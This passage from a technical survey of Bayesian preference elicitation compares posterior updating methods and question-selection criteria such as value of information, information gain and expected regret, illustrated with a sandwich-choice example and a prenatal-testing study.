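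A Gaussian allows negative weights, so the procedure cuts it off at zero. The procedure also lets the total of the weights vary, because multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change which option is better. But the total does affect how reliable the answers are, as with the normalised sandwich weights earlier. With the error's standard deviation (σ) fixed at 1 and five weights centred on 10, the total starts at 50 or more. That is equivalent to assuming a σ of 0.02 or less when the weights add up to 1, while the simulated decision makers had a σ of 0.1 or 0.2. The procedure therefore initially treats answers as more reliable than they are, although later answers can lower the total.

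The Bayesian procedure can recover from an early mistake. In Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard's example, there are 101 options with scores (0, 100), (1, 99) and so on up to (100, 0). The decision maker puts a weight of 0.6 on the lower score, so the balanced option (50, 50) is best for her, with a utility of 50. She mistakenly says she prefers (24, 76) to it. The robust approach would then recommend one of the two extreme options, which are the worst for her, with a utility of 40. The Bayesian procedure asks five more questions, which she answers correctly, and recommends (47, 53), with a utility of 49.4.

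### Is the posterior really Gaussian?

In their 2020 paper on large option sets, Bourdache and colleagues justify this method with two incorrect statements. The first is that a Gaussian prior leads to a Gaussian posterior. The second is that no conjugate prior is known for these answers when there are several weights. A family of distributions is conjugate if a prior from the family always leads to a posterior in the same family.

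The posterior is an average of Gaussians, one for each possible z, but it is generally not Gaussian itself because those Gaussians have different centres. *Conjugate Bayes for probit regression via unified skew-normals* (Durante, 2018) proves that a Gaussian prior combined with probit answers gives a unified skew-normal distribution. This is a Gaussian multiplied by a factor that favours weights that agree with the answers.

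The case of a single weight shows the size of the discrepancy. Take a standard normal prior, an error with a standard deviation of 1 and a score difference of q. After the answer x, the posterior density is

2 φ(w) Φ(qw)

where φ is the standard normal density. With q = 1, the mean moves from 0 to 0.56 and the skewness is 0.14, which is hard to distinguish from a Gaussian by eye. With q = 3, the mean is 0.76 and the skewness 0.67. As q grows, the posterior approaches half a bell curve, with nothing below zero. The Gaussian approximation is therefore good for questions that reveal little and poor for questions that reveal a lot.

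Durante also answers the second statement by showing that a unified skew-normal prior gives a unified skew-normal posterior. The family, which includes the Gaussian, is therefore conjugate to probit answers for any number of weights. This result was public two years before the 2020 paper. *Bayesian Conjugacy in Probit, Tobit, Multinomial Probit and Extensions* (Anceschi, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) confirms it and extends it to related models, including choices among more than two options.

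The exact posterior is useful in practice because it is easy to sample. Each draw combines an ordinary Gaussian vector with a truncated Gaussian vector that has one dimension for each answer. The draws are independent, so no early ones need to be discarded. On gene data with 517 coefficients, Durante's sampler produced 887 draws a second, compared with 13 for Albert and Chib's method. For the worst-affected coefficient, 20,000 draws from Albert and Chib's method were only as informative as 55 independent draws.

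The exact method slows down as answers accumulate and is practical up to a few hundred of them. That is enough for preference elicitation, since few people would answer more than a few dozen questions. The theorem doesn't cover the rule that weights cannot be negative, but discarding every draw with a negative weight gives an exact sample from the restricted posterior.

### Replacing the posterior with a matching Gaussian

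Moment matching calculates the mean and variance of the true posterior, then replaces that posterior with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. Guo and Sanner borrowed a version of it from TrueSkill, a system that rates players from the results of team games. They treat each option as a team and its attributes as the players. Each attribute's contribution to utility has an independent Gaussian, and an answer counts as a win for the chosen option.

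Suppose ham and cheese are two possible fillings, each with a mean utility of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the decision maker prefers ham on rye to cheese on rye. Ignoring noise and the threshold for "no preference", the update works as follows:

1. Both sandwiches have the same bread, so it cancels out and its distribution stays as it was.
2. The gap between ham and cheese has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1.
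3. The answer means that the gap is positive. A Gaussian with its negative half removed has a mean of 11.3 and a standard deviation of 8.5.
4. The procedure shares this change between the fillings in proportion to their variances. Ham rises to 55.6, cheese falls to 44.4, and both standard deviations fall to 8.3.

These means and standard deviations are exact, but the independent Gaussians omit the correlation between the two utilities. Once we know that ham beats cheese, that correlation is 0.47 in the exact posterior. If later answers show that ham is worse than expected, cheese is probably worse too. Guo and Sanner's procedure sets the correlation to zero, so it misses this inference.

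In return, it stores only 200 numbers for 100 attributes, while a Gaussian with all its correlations needs 5,150. It is also fast. With 20 options and three possible answers to each query, comparing all 190 pairs requires 570 trial updates. This took 10.4 seconds on a 2010 desktop computer, or about 18 milliseconds per update.

Sauré and Vielma keep the correlations and use logistic errors. Their method is efficient because an answer depends on the weights only through the utility gap w·q, which is a single number however many weights there are. If the current Gaussian has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the gap has mean m = μ·q and variance v² = qᵀΣq. The update after the answer x has three steps:

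1. Take a standard normal variable and multiply its density at each value Z by the probability of the answer, 1/(1 + exp(−m − vZ)).
2. Calculate the mean E(Z) and variance Var(Z) of the result. Each is a one-dimensional integral, which takes a computer almost no time.
3. Set the new mean to μ + E(Z) Σq/v, and the new covariance to Σ − (1 − Var(Z)) Σqqᵀ Σ/v².

We can picture the current beliefs as a credibility ellipsoid, centred on the best estimate and containing, say, 95% of the probability. An answer moves the ellipsoid's centre towards the weights that agree with the answer and flattens the ellipsoid in one direction, which multiplies its volume by √Var(Z). The volume falls by 40% for a question with m = 0 and no noise, and by 9% if the gap is uncertain by only as much as the noise (v = 1 in these units).

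Sauré and Vielma got worse results with an apparently simpler update, which cuts the ellipsoid in half, as the robust approach would, and draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the remaining half. This new ellipsoid is wider than the original in directions parallel to the cut, so uncertainty increases about preferences that the question didn't address.

Starting from a Gaussian prior, moment matching gives the correct mean and covariance after one answer. But the true posterior is no longer Gaussian, and the next update starts from a Gaussian approximation of it, so small errors can accumulate. The order of the answers can then slightly affect the result, which does not happen with exact updating when the errors in the answers are independent.

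### Weighted samples

A procedure can also represent the posterior with a weighted sample instead of a formula. It draws, for example, 1,000 weight vectors from the prior and gives each an equal share of the probability. After each answer, it multiplies every share by P(answer | w) and rescales the shares to add up to 1. The expected regret of an option is then its average regret over the sample, weighted by these shares. This works with any prior and any response model, including models that allow "no preference" answers, and each update takes one pass through the sample.

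The sample degrades, however, because most vectors soon have a negligible share. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Suppose δ is 0.8 and each question divides the vectors evenly, regardless of the earlier answers. Each answer then reduces the effective size by 26%, so a sample of 1,000 vectors has an effective size of 46 after 10 answers and 2 after 20. The effective size falls even faster when the answers are more reliable.

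The remedy is to draw new vectors from an approximation to the posterior. Bourdache and colleagues draw 100 new vectors from their Gaussian before each question, group them into 20 clusters, and weight each cluster's centre by its share of the vectors. They use the weighted centres only to calculate regret faster, and update the Gaussian itself after each answer. Using more than 20 clusters took longer without noticeably improving the recommendations.

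### Keeping one probability for each option

Each question cuts the space of weights in two along a flat surface, so a series of questions divides it into polyhedra. Under the constant-error model with a uniform prior, the exact posterior density is constant within each polyhedron and depends only on how many answers the weights there contradict. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, a 2007 paper by Toubia and colleagues, uses this idea. According to Sauré and Vielma, the number of polyhedra grows exponentially with the number of questions, so the practical version keeps only a fixed number of the most probable ones.

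A coarser method fixes the pieces in advance. It divides the weights into optimality polyhedra, one for each option that could be best, and keeps a single probability for each. In the sandwich shop these are the three intervals for cheese, ham and duck. With no other information, the prior probability of each polyhedron is its share of the total volume. Each answer divides the weights into those that agree with it and those that don't, and there are three cases:

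- If a polyhedron lies wholly inside the region that agrees with the answer, the procedure multiplies its probability by δ.
- If it lies wholly outside, the procedure multiplies its probability by 1 − δ.
- If the boundary cuts through it, its probability stays the same.

The procedure then rescales the uncut polyhedra so that together they have the same total probability as before.

Suppose the decision maker says that she prefers duck to cheese, which is right if t is above 0.643. That boundary cuts through ham's interval. With δ = 0.8, the rule gives almost the same result as exact updating:

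| | Cheese | Ham | Duck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Polyhedra rule | 0.235 | 0.200 | 0.565 |
| Exact updating | 0.241 | 0.179 | 0.579 |

Under the polyhedra rule, a correct answer never lowers the probability of the truly best option, as long as δ is above one half. Exact updating doesn't guarantee this. If t is really 0.65, ham is best and "duck rather than cheese" is a correct answer, yet exact updating lowers the probability of ham from 0.200 to 0.179. This happens because cheese is better than duck over most of the interval where ham is best. The polyhedra rule avoids this drop only by ignoring that evidence, and if a question cuts every polyhedron, the answer leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

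Finding which polyhedra the boundary cuts takes the most computation. An exact check requires solving two linear programs for each polyhedron. To save time, the procedure can first surround each polyhedron with the smallest possible ball. If the whole ball is on one side of the boundary, so is the polyhedron, and no linear program is necessary. With this shortcut, the time between questions is less than a second for 100 options and five criteria.

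### When the utility formula is unknown

All these methods assume that we know the aggregation function but not its weights. With a Gaussian process, we don't need to know the function. We treat the options' utilities as the unknowns and give them a joint Gaussian distribution, in which options with similar scores have highly correlated utilities. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard trace the use of Gaussian processes for preferences to Chu and Ghahramani in 2005.

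Suppose the correlation between two sandwiches is exp(−D²/50), where D is the distance between their scores. Ham and cheese then have a correlation of 0.85, ham and fish 0.82, and ham and duck 0.31. If the decision maker prefers ham to duck, the estimate for each sandwich moves in proportion to its correlation with ham minus its correlation with duck:

| Cheese | Ham | Fish | Duck |
|---|---|---|---|
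| +0.73 | +0.69 | +0.15 | −0.69 |

Cheese rises slightly more than ham, although the question didn't mention cheese, because it resembles ham and is very different from duck. The weighted sum gave a similar result without assuming anything about distances, since the answer "ham rather than duck" made a low t more likely.

An ordinary Gaussian process is so flexible that it doesn't require utility to rise with the scores. If every sandwich has the same mean utility at the start, the egg sandwich (6, 6) has a 50% chance of beating ham (7, 7), even though ham is better on both criteria. Any aggregation function with non-negative weights rules this out before the first question, which is why Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard prefer to fix the formula. The Gaussian process is more useful when no formula is credible, as with the person whose truthful answers fitted no weighted sum. Its posterior after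 probit answers is again unified skew-normal, so the exact results also apply here.

### Choosing a prior

Every method needs a starting distribution. A uniform prior over the weights favors some options over others, even though it seems neutral. For example, it gives cheese a probability of 0.5 because cheese has the longest interval. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods* points out that earlier polyhedral methods implicitly assumed a uniform prior, although they contained no probabilities.

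As criteria are added, a uniform prior over the weights assigns less probability to a decision maker who cares almost entirely about one criterion, such as price. With n criteria, the probability that a particular criterion has a weight above 0.9 is 0.1^(n−1), which is 10% with two criteria but only 1 in 10,000 with five.

Bourdache and colleagues use a Gaussian prior in which each weight has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10 before normalisation. They describe it as rather flat, but it is less flat after normalisation. With two criteria and no negative weights, the probability that t is above 0.9 is about 4.5%, less than half that under a uniform prior. For Choquet integrals, the 2019 version centres the coefficients for single criteria on 10 and those for interactions on 0, so its starting estimate is that the criteria don't interact.

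The third possibility is to learn the prior from other people. Chajewska and Koller, in *Utilities as Random Variables* (2000), assume that a population contains several groups, each with its own Gaussian distribution of preferences. They fitted this model to data from 51 women considering prenatal tests, each of whom had rated 22 outcomes. A model with three groups fitted best. Asking each woman about every outcome would have been impractical, because there were 66 plausible outcomes and interviewers could cover only about 10 an hour.

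In simulations, combining a person's answers with the population prior gave more accurate estimates than fitting the answers alone, and the error fell faster. An interviewer can also use the prior to identify someone whose answers fit none of the groups, and then check for mistakes. However, the women had rated the outcomes both by choosing between gambles and by marking a scale, and these methods are known to produce very different utilities. A prior learned from one kind of question may therefore be wrong for another.

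A moderately bad prior lengthens the interview without ruining the result. Under the constant-error model with δ = 0.8, a right answer multiplies the odds of the truth against a rival by 4 if the two predict different answers to the question. If the truth starts with a probability of 1%, it needs four more right answers than wrong ones to become more likely than not. If it starts at 1 in 10,000, it needs seven more. Since 80% of answers are right, the lead of right answers over wrong ones grows by 0.6 per question on average, so reaching these leads takes about 7 and 12 questions, respectively.

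An overconfident prior is much worse. If the procedure begins with a Gaussian for t with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the true value of 0.9 is 12 standard deviations away, and its density is about 10³¹ times lower than at the peak. Right answers would have to outnumber wrong ones by at least 52 to overcome this. If the prior gives the true weights a probability of exactly zero, no number of answers can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability and the result is always zero.

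## Which question should be asked next?

A procedure can evaluate a question before asking it. The current beliefs give the probability of each answer, and Bayes' rule gives the beliefs that would follow, so the procedure can work out what it would recommend after each answer. Researchers disagree about whether to value an answer only by how much it improves the recommendation or by everything it reveals about the weights. These two criteria can lead to different questions, and the choice of question also depends on how often the decision maker answers incorrectly.

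### The expected value of information

The expected value of information is the rise in the utility of the recommendation that we can expect from an answer. For a query with possible answers a, it is

Σ P(a) × max E[f_w(x) | a] − max E[f_w(x)]

where each maximum is over the options x. The first part is the expected utility of the recommendation if we ask, and the second is its expected utility if we don't.

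This value is never negative, because the procedure could always ignore the answer and keep its present recommendation. It is zero if no answer would change the recommendation, however much the answers would reveal. (The formula leaves out the effort of answering.)

Suppose again that every flavour weight t from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The average t is 0.5, so the expected utilities are 7 for cheese, 7 for ham, 6 for fish and 5 for duck. With no questions, the best recommendation is cheese or ham, worth 7. If the decision maker never errs, asking her to compare cheese with duck has the following value:

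1. Cheese is better than duck if t is below 0.643, so she answers "cheese" with probability 0.643.
2. After "cheese", the average t is 0.321. Cheese is then the best recommendation, with an expected utility of 7.714.
3. After "duck", the average t is 0.821. Duck is then the best recommendation, with an expected utility of 8.214.
4. The average over the two answers is 0.643 × 7.714 + 0.357 × 8.214 = 7.893, so the question is worth 0.893.

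Someone who knew t exactly would always choose the right sandwich and get 7.95 on average, so this one question provides 94% of the value of perfect knowledge.

### Gamble questions and prenatal tests

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) builds a complete procedure around this criterion, with prenatal diagnosis as the example. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or neither, and later has to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling is riskier than amniocentesis, but more accurate, and doctors can perform it earlier. Many doctors recommended testing to every woman over 35. Chajewska and colleagues objected that the best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a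 child with Down's syndrome.

The unknowns in their model are the utilities of 108 possible outcomes, scaled from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The options are strategies, which specify what to do at each decision given what the woman knows by then. A strategy's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility, so the procedure can find the best strategy by replacing every unknown utility with its current mean.

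The questions are standard gambles. A woman chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability s and the worst with probability 1 − s. If she prefers the certain outcome, its utility must be above s. A typical medical version describes a health condition and offers a pill that cures it with probability s and otherwise causes a painless death.

Traditional interviewers repeat this question with different values of s until the person is indifferent, and then move on to the next outcome. Chajewska and colleagues instead ask whichever question has the highest expected value of information, so consecutive questions often concern different outcomes. They call s the split point, because the answer splits the range of possible utilities in two.

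There are infinitely many split points for each outcome, but Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best one is always a point where two strategies tie. The sandwich shop shows why. Suppose we could ask directly whether t is above some value c, and would recommend cheese after "no" and duck after "yes". Averaging the utility of cheese from 0 to c and that of duck from c to 1 gives an expected utility of

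5 + 9c − 7c²

This is highest at c = 9/14 = 0.643, where cheese and duck are equally good. With any other split point, the procedure would recommend the worse of the two for values of t between c and 0.643.

In general, each strategy's expected utility is a linear function of the utility of the outcome in question, and the same argument applies to any two strategies. If n strategies are each best for some value of that utility, the procedure has to check at most 2n − 1 split points. Chajewska and colleagues also prove that n is at most the number of nodes in the decision tree, although the total number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

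The argument is simplest when the utilities of different outcomes are independent. If they are correlated and follow a Gaussian distribution, the method still works for the first question, because the expected values of the other utilities change linearly with the one learned. The answer then truncates the Gaussian, and the procedure replaces what remains with a new Gaussian before choosing the next question.

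They tested the procedure on the utilities of the 51 women from whom Chajewska and Koller learned their prior. They estimated the prior from four fifths of the women, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every woman had been in the test group. They ran the tests separately for each maternal age, because the risk of an abnormality rises with age. They stopped asking questions when the expected loss fell below a threshold.

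| Threshold | Average number of questions | Most questions | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 16 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9–9.0 | 16 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

The ranges cover the different ages. The interviews were very short for a problem with 108 outcomes, but the largest loss under the looser threshold was more than a quarter of the distance between the worst outcome and the best. The procedure usually overestimated the loss, so it rarely stopped too early.

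### Does this method tolerate errors?

The basic algorithm of 2000 doesn't tolerate mistaken answers because it has no response model, although Bourdache and colleagues credit this line of work with tolerating them. When a woman chooses the certain outcome, the algorithm gives zero probability to every utility below s for that outcome. The prior makes the method Bayesian, but a wrong answer still permanently rules out the true utility, as it does in the robust approach.

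The procedure also can't detect the mistake. Exposing it would take a question whose answer already has probability 1 in the model, and the procedure never asks such a question because its expected value of information is zero. The experiment did not reveal this weakness because the answers came from recorded utilities and were always consistent with them.

Chajewska and colleagues note that answers to gamble questions are least reliable near the point of indifference, and they count it as an advantage that their questions usually avoid this point. On average, the first split point was 0.41 away from the woman's true utility, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13, so the questions get harder as the interview goes on.

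In principle, a response model can simply replace the hard constraint. If the error rate e is constant and below one half, the best split point is still one where two strategies tie, because errors multiply the effect of moving the split point by 1 − 2e without changing where the maximum lies.

### Information gain

Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights, measured in bits. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If H stands for uncertainty, the gain from a query is H(w) minus the average of H(w | a) over the possible answers. The same quantity can be written as

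H(a) − E[H(a | w)]

This form is easier to calculate because it involves the uncertainty of a single answer rather than of all the weights. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is under the current distribution over the weights. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the weights were known, which is the part due to noise.

If the decision maker never makes mistakes, the second term is zero, and the best question is the one closest to a 50–50 split. With a constant error rate, the second term is the same for every question, so only the first term affects the ranking and an even split is still best. With logistic errors, the second term is larger for pairs that many possible decision makers would find nearly tied, so those pairs become less attractive.

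The table gives the expected value of information, in points of utility, and the information gain for all six questions in the sandwich shop. The logistic errors have the same scale as before, s = 0.91.

| Query | No errors: value | No errors: bits | 20% errors: value | 20% errors: bits | Logistic: value | Logistic: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese or duck | 0.893 | 0.94 | 0.276 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
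| Cheese or fish | 0.891 | 0.95 | 0.281 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Fish or duck | 0.889 | 0.92 | 0.267 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Ham or duck | 0.870 | 0.88 | 0.252 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Fish or ham | 0.813 | 0.81 | 0.225 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Cheese or ham | 0.750 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

When there are no errors, asking about cheese against ham gives the most information, because it splits the range exactly in half, but it has the least value. After the answer "ham", t could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and the procedure recommends duck, which could be up to 2 points worse for her than ham. The uncertainty left after asking about cheese against duck matters less, because she can lose at most 0.57 points, even though the procedure will never recommend ham.

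Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, object to information gain in general because it treats everything the procedure could learn about someone alike, when often only a small part of it affects the recommendation. But they say information gain is often easier to compute. It also doesn't depend on the list of options, which helps if the list might change later.

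### How errors change the best question

With a constant error rate of 20%, the value of every question falls by more than half. Cheese against ham goes from the least valuable question to the most valuable, at 0.30, while cheese against duck drops to 0.276.

This happens because a single answer is no longer strong enough to justify recommending duck. If she says that she prefers duck to cheese, the average t rises only to 0.67, where duck is worth 6.7 and ham 7. The procedure will recommend either cheese or ham whatever she answers, so it should ask the question that best separates those two. Cheese against duck remains the best question only while the error rate is below about 14%.

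Logistic errors have the opposite effect, and cheese against duck becomes the best question by a wide margin, because most people would find it easy to choose between such different sandwiches. Averaged over all values of t, the chance of a wrong answer is 9% for cheese against duck and 27% for cheese against ham. The errors remove little of the value of asking about cheese and duck, but most of the value of asking about any two similar sandwiches.

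The response model therefore affects the choice of questions as well as the updating. A procedure that assumed a constant 20% error rate would ask this decision maker about cheese and ham. If her errors were logistic, that first question would be worth 0.30, while another question would have been worth 0.80.

### Shrinking the credibility region

A third approach is to choose the question expected to shrink the credibility ellipsoid the most. *Incremental Elicitation of Rank-Dependent Aggregation Functions* credits this idea to Sauré and Vielma, who find such questions with mixed-integer programming, a standard technique for optimisation problems that include yes-or-no choices.

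The best questions compare two options whose utility gap has a mean m near zero, so that either answer is plausible, and a standard deviation v much larger than the noise. Two nearly identical options also have an m near zero, but their v is small, so we learn little from the answer.

This criterion is closely related to information gain. The uncertainty of a Gaussian in bits is the base-2 logarithm of its ellipsoid's volume plus a constant, so halving the volume gains one bit. The relation is approximate because the true posterior is not Gaussian. An error-free answer to a question with m = 0 carries one bit, but it reduces the volume of the matching ellipsoid by only 40%, or 0.73 bits.

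Like information gain, shrinking the region can favor a less valuable question. With a uniform prior and no errors, cheese against ham reduces the variance of t by 75% and cheese against duck by 69%, but the second question is worth more to the person who will eat the sandwich.

### The current solution strategy with expected regret

All these criteria require simulating the answers to many questions. The current solution strategy avoids this by asking the user to compare the current recommendation with its strongest rival. *Incremental Elicitation of Rank-Dependent Aggregation Functions based on Bayesian Linear Regression* uses a Bayesian version of this strategy, which selects both alternatives using pairwise expected regrets instead of maximum regrets.

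The pairwise expected regret of ham against cheese, for example, is the average of 2 − 4t over the values of t where cheese is better (below 0.5), counting zero elsewhere. This comes to 0.5. The full table for the uniform prior is:

| Recommended | Against cheese | Against duck | Against fish | Against ham | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Duck | 2.89 | 0 | 1.33 | 2.45 | 2.89 |
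| Fish | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.13 | 1.56 |
| Ham | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.50 |

The minimax expected regret is 0.5, so the procedure recommends ham, and the next question compares ham with cheese. The robust version also recommended ham, but its next question compared ham with duck, because duck can beat ham by 3 and cheese by only 2. Averaging puts cheese ahead of duck, because cheese beats ham over half the range and duck beats it over less than a third.

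How good a question ham against cheese is depends on how she makes errors. Of the six questions, it is the best if she errs at a constant rate of 20%, the second worst if her errors are logistic, and the worst if she never errs. The strategy cannot adapt to these differences because it chooses the question using only the current beliefs about the weights. The response model affects that choice only through how earlier answers changed those beliefs.

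Starting from cheese, which ties with ham for the highest expected utility, would make the strategy much better in this example. For any two options x and y, the average utility of whichever is better equals the expected utility of x plus the pairwise expected regret of x against y. The strongest rival to cheese would be duck, with a regret of 0.893, which is exactly the expected value of information of the best question when there are no errors.

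### The best question is also the best shortlist

This match between regret and the value of information is an instance of a general theorem. *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) compares two uses for a set of options. A shop can offer the set as a shortlist, from which the customer takes what she likes best, or it can ask her which option in the set she prefers and use the answer to recommend anything on the menu. If she never errs, the best shortlist of a given size is also a best question of that size, even though the shortlist is meant to offer her something she likes and the question is meant to test her preferences. Viappiani and Boutilier first published the Bayesian version in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010).

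The proof compares the expected utility of a set S in each role:

1. S is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a shortlist. After she answers, the procedure can recommend the option she chose, or something better.
2. Replace each option in S with whatever the procedure would recommend if she chose that option. Call the new set T(S).
3. T(S) is worth at least as much as a shortlist as S is as a question. She now picks her favourite from those recommendations herself, instead of receiving the one the procedure assigned to her answer.
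4. Now let S be the best question. By step 3, some shortlist is worth at least as much as S, so the best shortlist is too. By step 1, the best shortlist is worth at least as much again when used as a question. It must therefore be a best question.

In the sandwich shop, if S is fish and ham, the procedure would recommend cheese after the answer "ham" and duck after "fish", so T(S) is cheese and duck. Asking about fish and ham leads to an expected utility of 7.813, while T(S) has an expected utility of 7.893 as a shortlist.

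| Pair | No errors: as a shortlist | No errors: as a question | 20% errors: as a shortlist | 20% errors: as a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese and duck | 7.893 | 7.893 | 7.136 | 7.276 |
| Cheese and fish | 7.563 | 7.891 | 7.138 | 7.281 |
| Cheese and ham | 7.500 | 7.750 | 7.300 | 7.300 |
| Ham and duck | 7.450 | 7.870 | 6.870 | 7.252 |
| Fish and ham | 7.125 | 7.813 | 6.875 | 7.225 |
| Fish and duck | 6.333 | 7.889 | 6.000 | 7.267 |

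When answers contain no errors, the best shortlist is cheese and duck, and it has the same value as a shortlist and as a question, as the theorem implies. But a good question can make a poor shortlist. Fish and duck make the worst shortlist of the six, yet the value of asking about them is only 0.004 below that of the best question.

The two options with the highest expected utility, cheese and ham, also don't make the best shortlist. Together they are worth 7.5. Viappiani and Boutilier give a starker example with four laptops and two equally likely types of customer, one who cares only about processor speed and the other only about battery life. The two laptops with the highest expected utility are both compromises and are worth 0.6 as a shortlist. The fastest laptop and the one with the longest battery life are worth 1 together, because every customer finds her favourite.

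The theorem reduces the work of finding the best question by a factor of about n for n options. Finding the question directly requires working out the best recommendation after every possible answer to every possible question, while finding the best shortlist doesn't require any recommendations. The theorem also implies that, if she never errs, imaginary options cannot make a better question than real ones, because T replaces them with real options without making the question worse. This is reassuring because some behavioural researchers criticise questions about imaginary products.

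### What survives when she makes mistakes

Viappiani and Boutilier prove almost the same result for a constant error rate. The best shortlist of at most k options is also a best question of at most k options. "At most" is necessary because each extra option gives the user another chance to choose wrongly. With a 20% error rate, ham alone is worth 7, but a choice between ham and duck is worth only 6.87.

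The example agrees with the theorem. Cheese and ham are now the best pair in both roles, worth 7.3 in each. The replacement step also finds this pair. If we start from cheese and duck, the procedure recommends cheese after the answer "cheese" and ham after the answer "duck", so T gives cheese and ham.

With logistic errors, the best shortlist is only guaranteed to be a nearly best question. The proof limits how much the errors can cost. If two options differ by d, the expected loss is d times the logistic chance of error:

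d / (1 + exp(d/s))

The loss is small when d is small, because the mistake hardly matters, and when d is large, because the mistake is rare. It peaks at 0.279 × s, when d is 1.279 × s and the chance of error is 22%. The best shortlist of two therefore falls short of the best question by at most 0.279 × s, which is 0.25 points on the sandwich scale for s = 0.91. In this example there is no shortfall, because cheese and duck are both the best shortlist and the best question, with a value of 7.80.

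The best shortlist and the best question can differ when the noise is very strong. Viappiani and Boutilier show this with five options whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and errors with s = 1, where even the largest possible difference in utility leaves a 27% chance of error. The best shortlist was worth 0.555 and the best question 0.570. The best question compared the two most extreme options, which gave the decision maker the clearest choice. Neither option was on the best shortlist, because neither was likely enough to suit her. The difference of 0.015 is far below the guaranteed limit of 0.279.

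All these results assume that a customer errs as often when she chooses from a shortlist as when she answers a question. She may well be more careful when she is about to pay. A shortlist would then be worth more than its value in the table, and the best shortlist might no longer be the best question.

### Why looking one question ahead can fail

Each criterion so far judges a question as if it were the last. This can lead to a poor first question in a longer interview, even when every answer is right. Suppose the sandwich eater will keep answering until the best sandwich is certain. If the first question is cheese against ham, the answer "cheese" shows that cheese is best, and after the answer "ham", a second question of ham against duck identifies the best. That takes 1.5 questions on average. Cheese against duck has the highest immediate value, but ham could still be best after either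 answer, so she always has to answer a second question.

Errors make the problem worse, because several answers may be useful together even when none is useful alone. Suppose earlier answers have left a 90% chance that t is 0.6, where ham is best, and a 10% chance that t is 0.9, where duck is best. The procedure recommends ham, and it would switch to duck only if the probability that t is 0.9 rose above one third. With a 20% error rate, one answer of "duck" raises that probability to 31%, which isn't enough. No other question provides stronger evidence, so every question has an expected value of zero.

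Two questions do have value. If she says "duck" both times, the probability rises to 64%, and duck's expected utility becomes 7.92, compared with 7 for ham. This happens 10% of the time, so the pair of questions is worth 0.092. A procedure that looks only one step ahead would see no reason to ask either. (How this affects stopping rules is a matter for the next section.)

Planning the whole interview would require a calculation that Chajewska and colleagues call intractable. With 10 options, there are 45 possible pairs to compare, and each comparison has two possible answers. Eight questions without repeats therefore allow about 2 × 10¹⁵ different sequences of questions and answers.

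### Searching a tree of future questions

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, search a small part of this tree with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They aim for the largest total fall in the variance of the weights over a fixed number of questions. Before each question, their procedure runs 300 simulated interviews, each in four steps:

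1. Starting from the present state, follow questions already in the tree until reaching a point where some possible next question is untried. At each branch, choose the question with the highest value of V/n + 2√(ln N / n), where V is the question's total reward so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it and N is the total number of simulations.
2. Add one untried question to the tree.
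3. Complete the interview with random questions, predict the answers from current beliefs, and calculate how much the variance would fall.
4. Add this result to the record of every question on the path.

The first part of the formula in step 1 favours questions that have done well so far, and the second favours questions that the search has rarely tried. After the last simulation, the procedure asks whichever first question has the highest average reward. Each simulation requires a new posterior, so Wang and colleagues use an approximation that takes less than a second.

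The tree search was compared with six other methods on problems with 6 to 10 options and 2 to 5 criteria, after 2, 4, 6 and 8 questions. Two of these methods chose the question that most reduced uncertainty, one about which option of each pair is better and the other about the options' positions in the ranking. Two more were versions of these that looked two questions ahead. Of the last two, one chose the question that split the possible preferences as evenly as possible, and the other chose at random. The table shows, for three of the six methods, in how many of 640 runs the tree search left less uncertainty.

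| Measure of remaining uncertainty | Pairwise, one step | Pairwise, two steps | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the weights | 466 | 465 | 588 |
| Which option of each pair is better | 408 | 419 | 524 |
| Positions in the ranking | 414 | 406 | 518 |

The tree search won most often on variance, as expected, because it tries to reduce variance. The other two rows are better evidence in its favor, because there it beat rivals designed to reduce the kind of uncertainty being measured or a closely related kind. Its lead generally grew with the number of questions, which Wang and colleagues attribute to planning ahead.

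Their experiment doesn't establish that explanation, though it is plausible. None of the rival methods chose questions by variance while looking only one step ahead, so part of the advantage may come from the variance criterion itself. Looking two steps ahead also did little to help the rival methods. The two-step pairwise method left more pairwise uncertainty than the one-step version in 350 of the 640 runs.

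The search may not look very far ahead either. With 10 options, 300 simulations allow fewer than seven for each possible first question, and the second part of the formula is then still about 1.85. With three weights and a uniform prior, the variances add up to only 0.17 before any questions are asked, so differences in reward can have little influence on the search. It will try all the first questions almost equally often, and most of the later questions in each simulated interview will be random.

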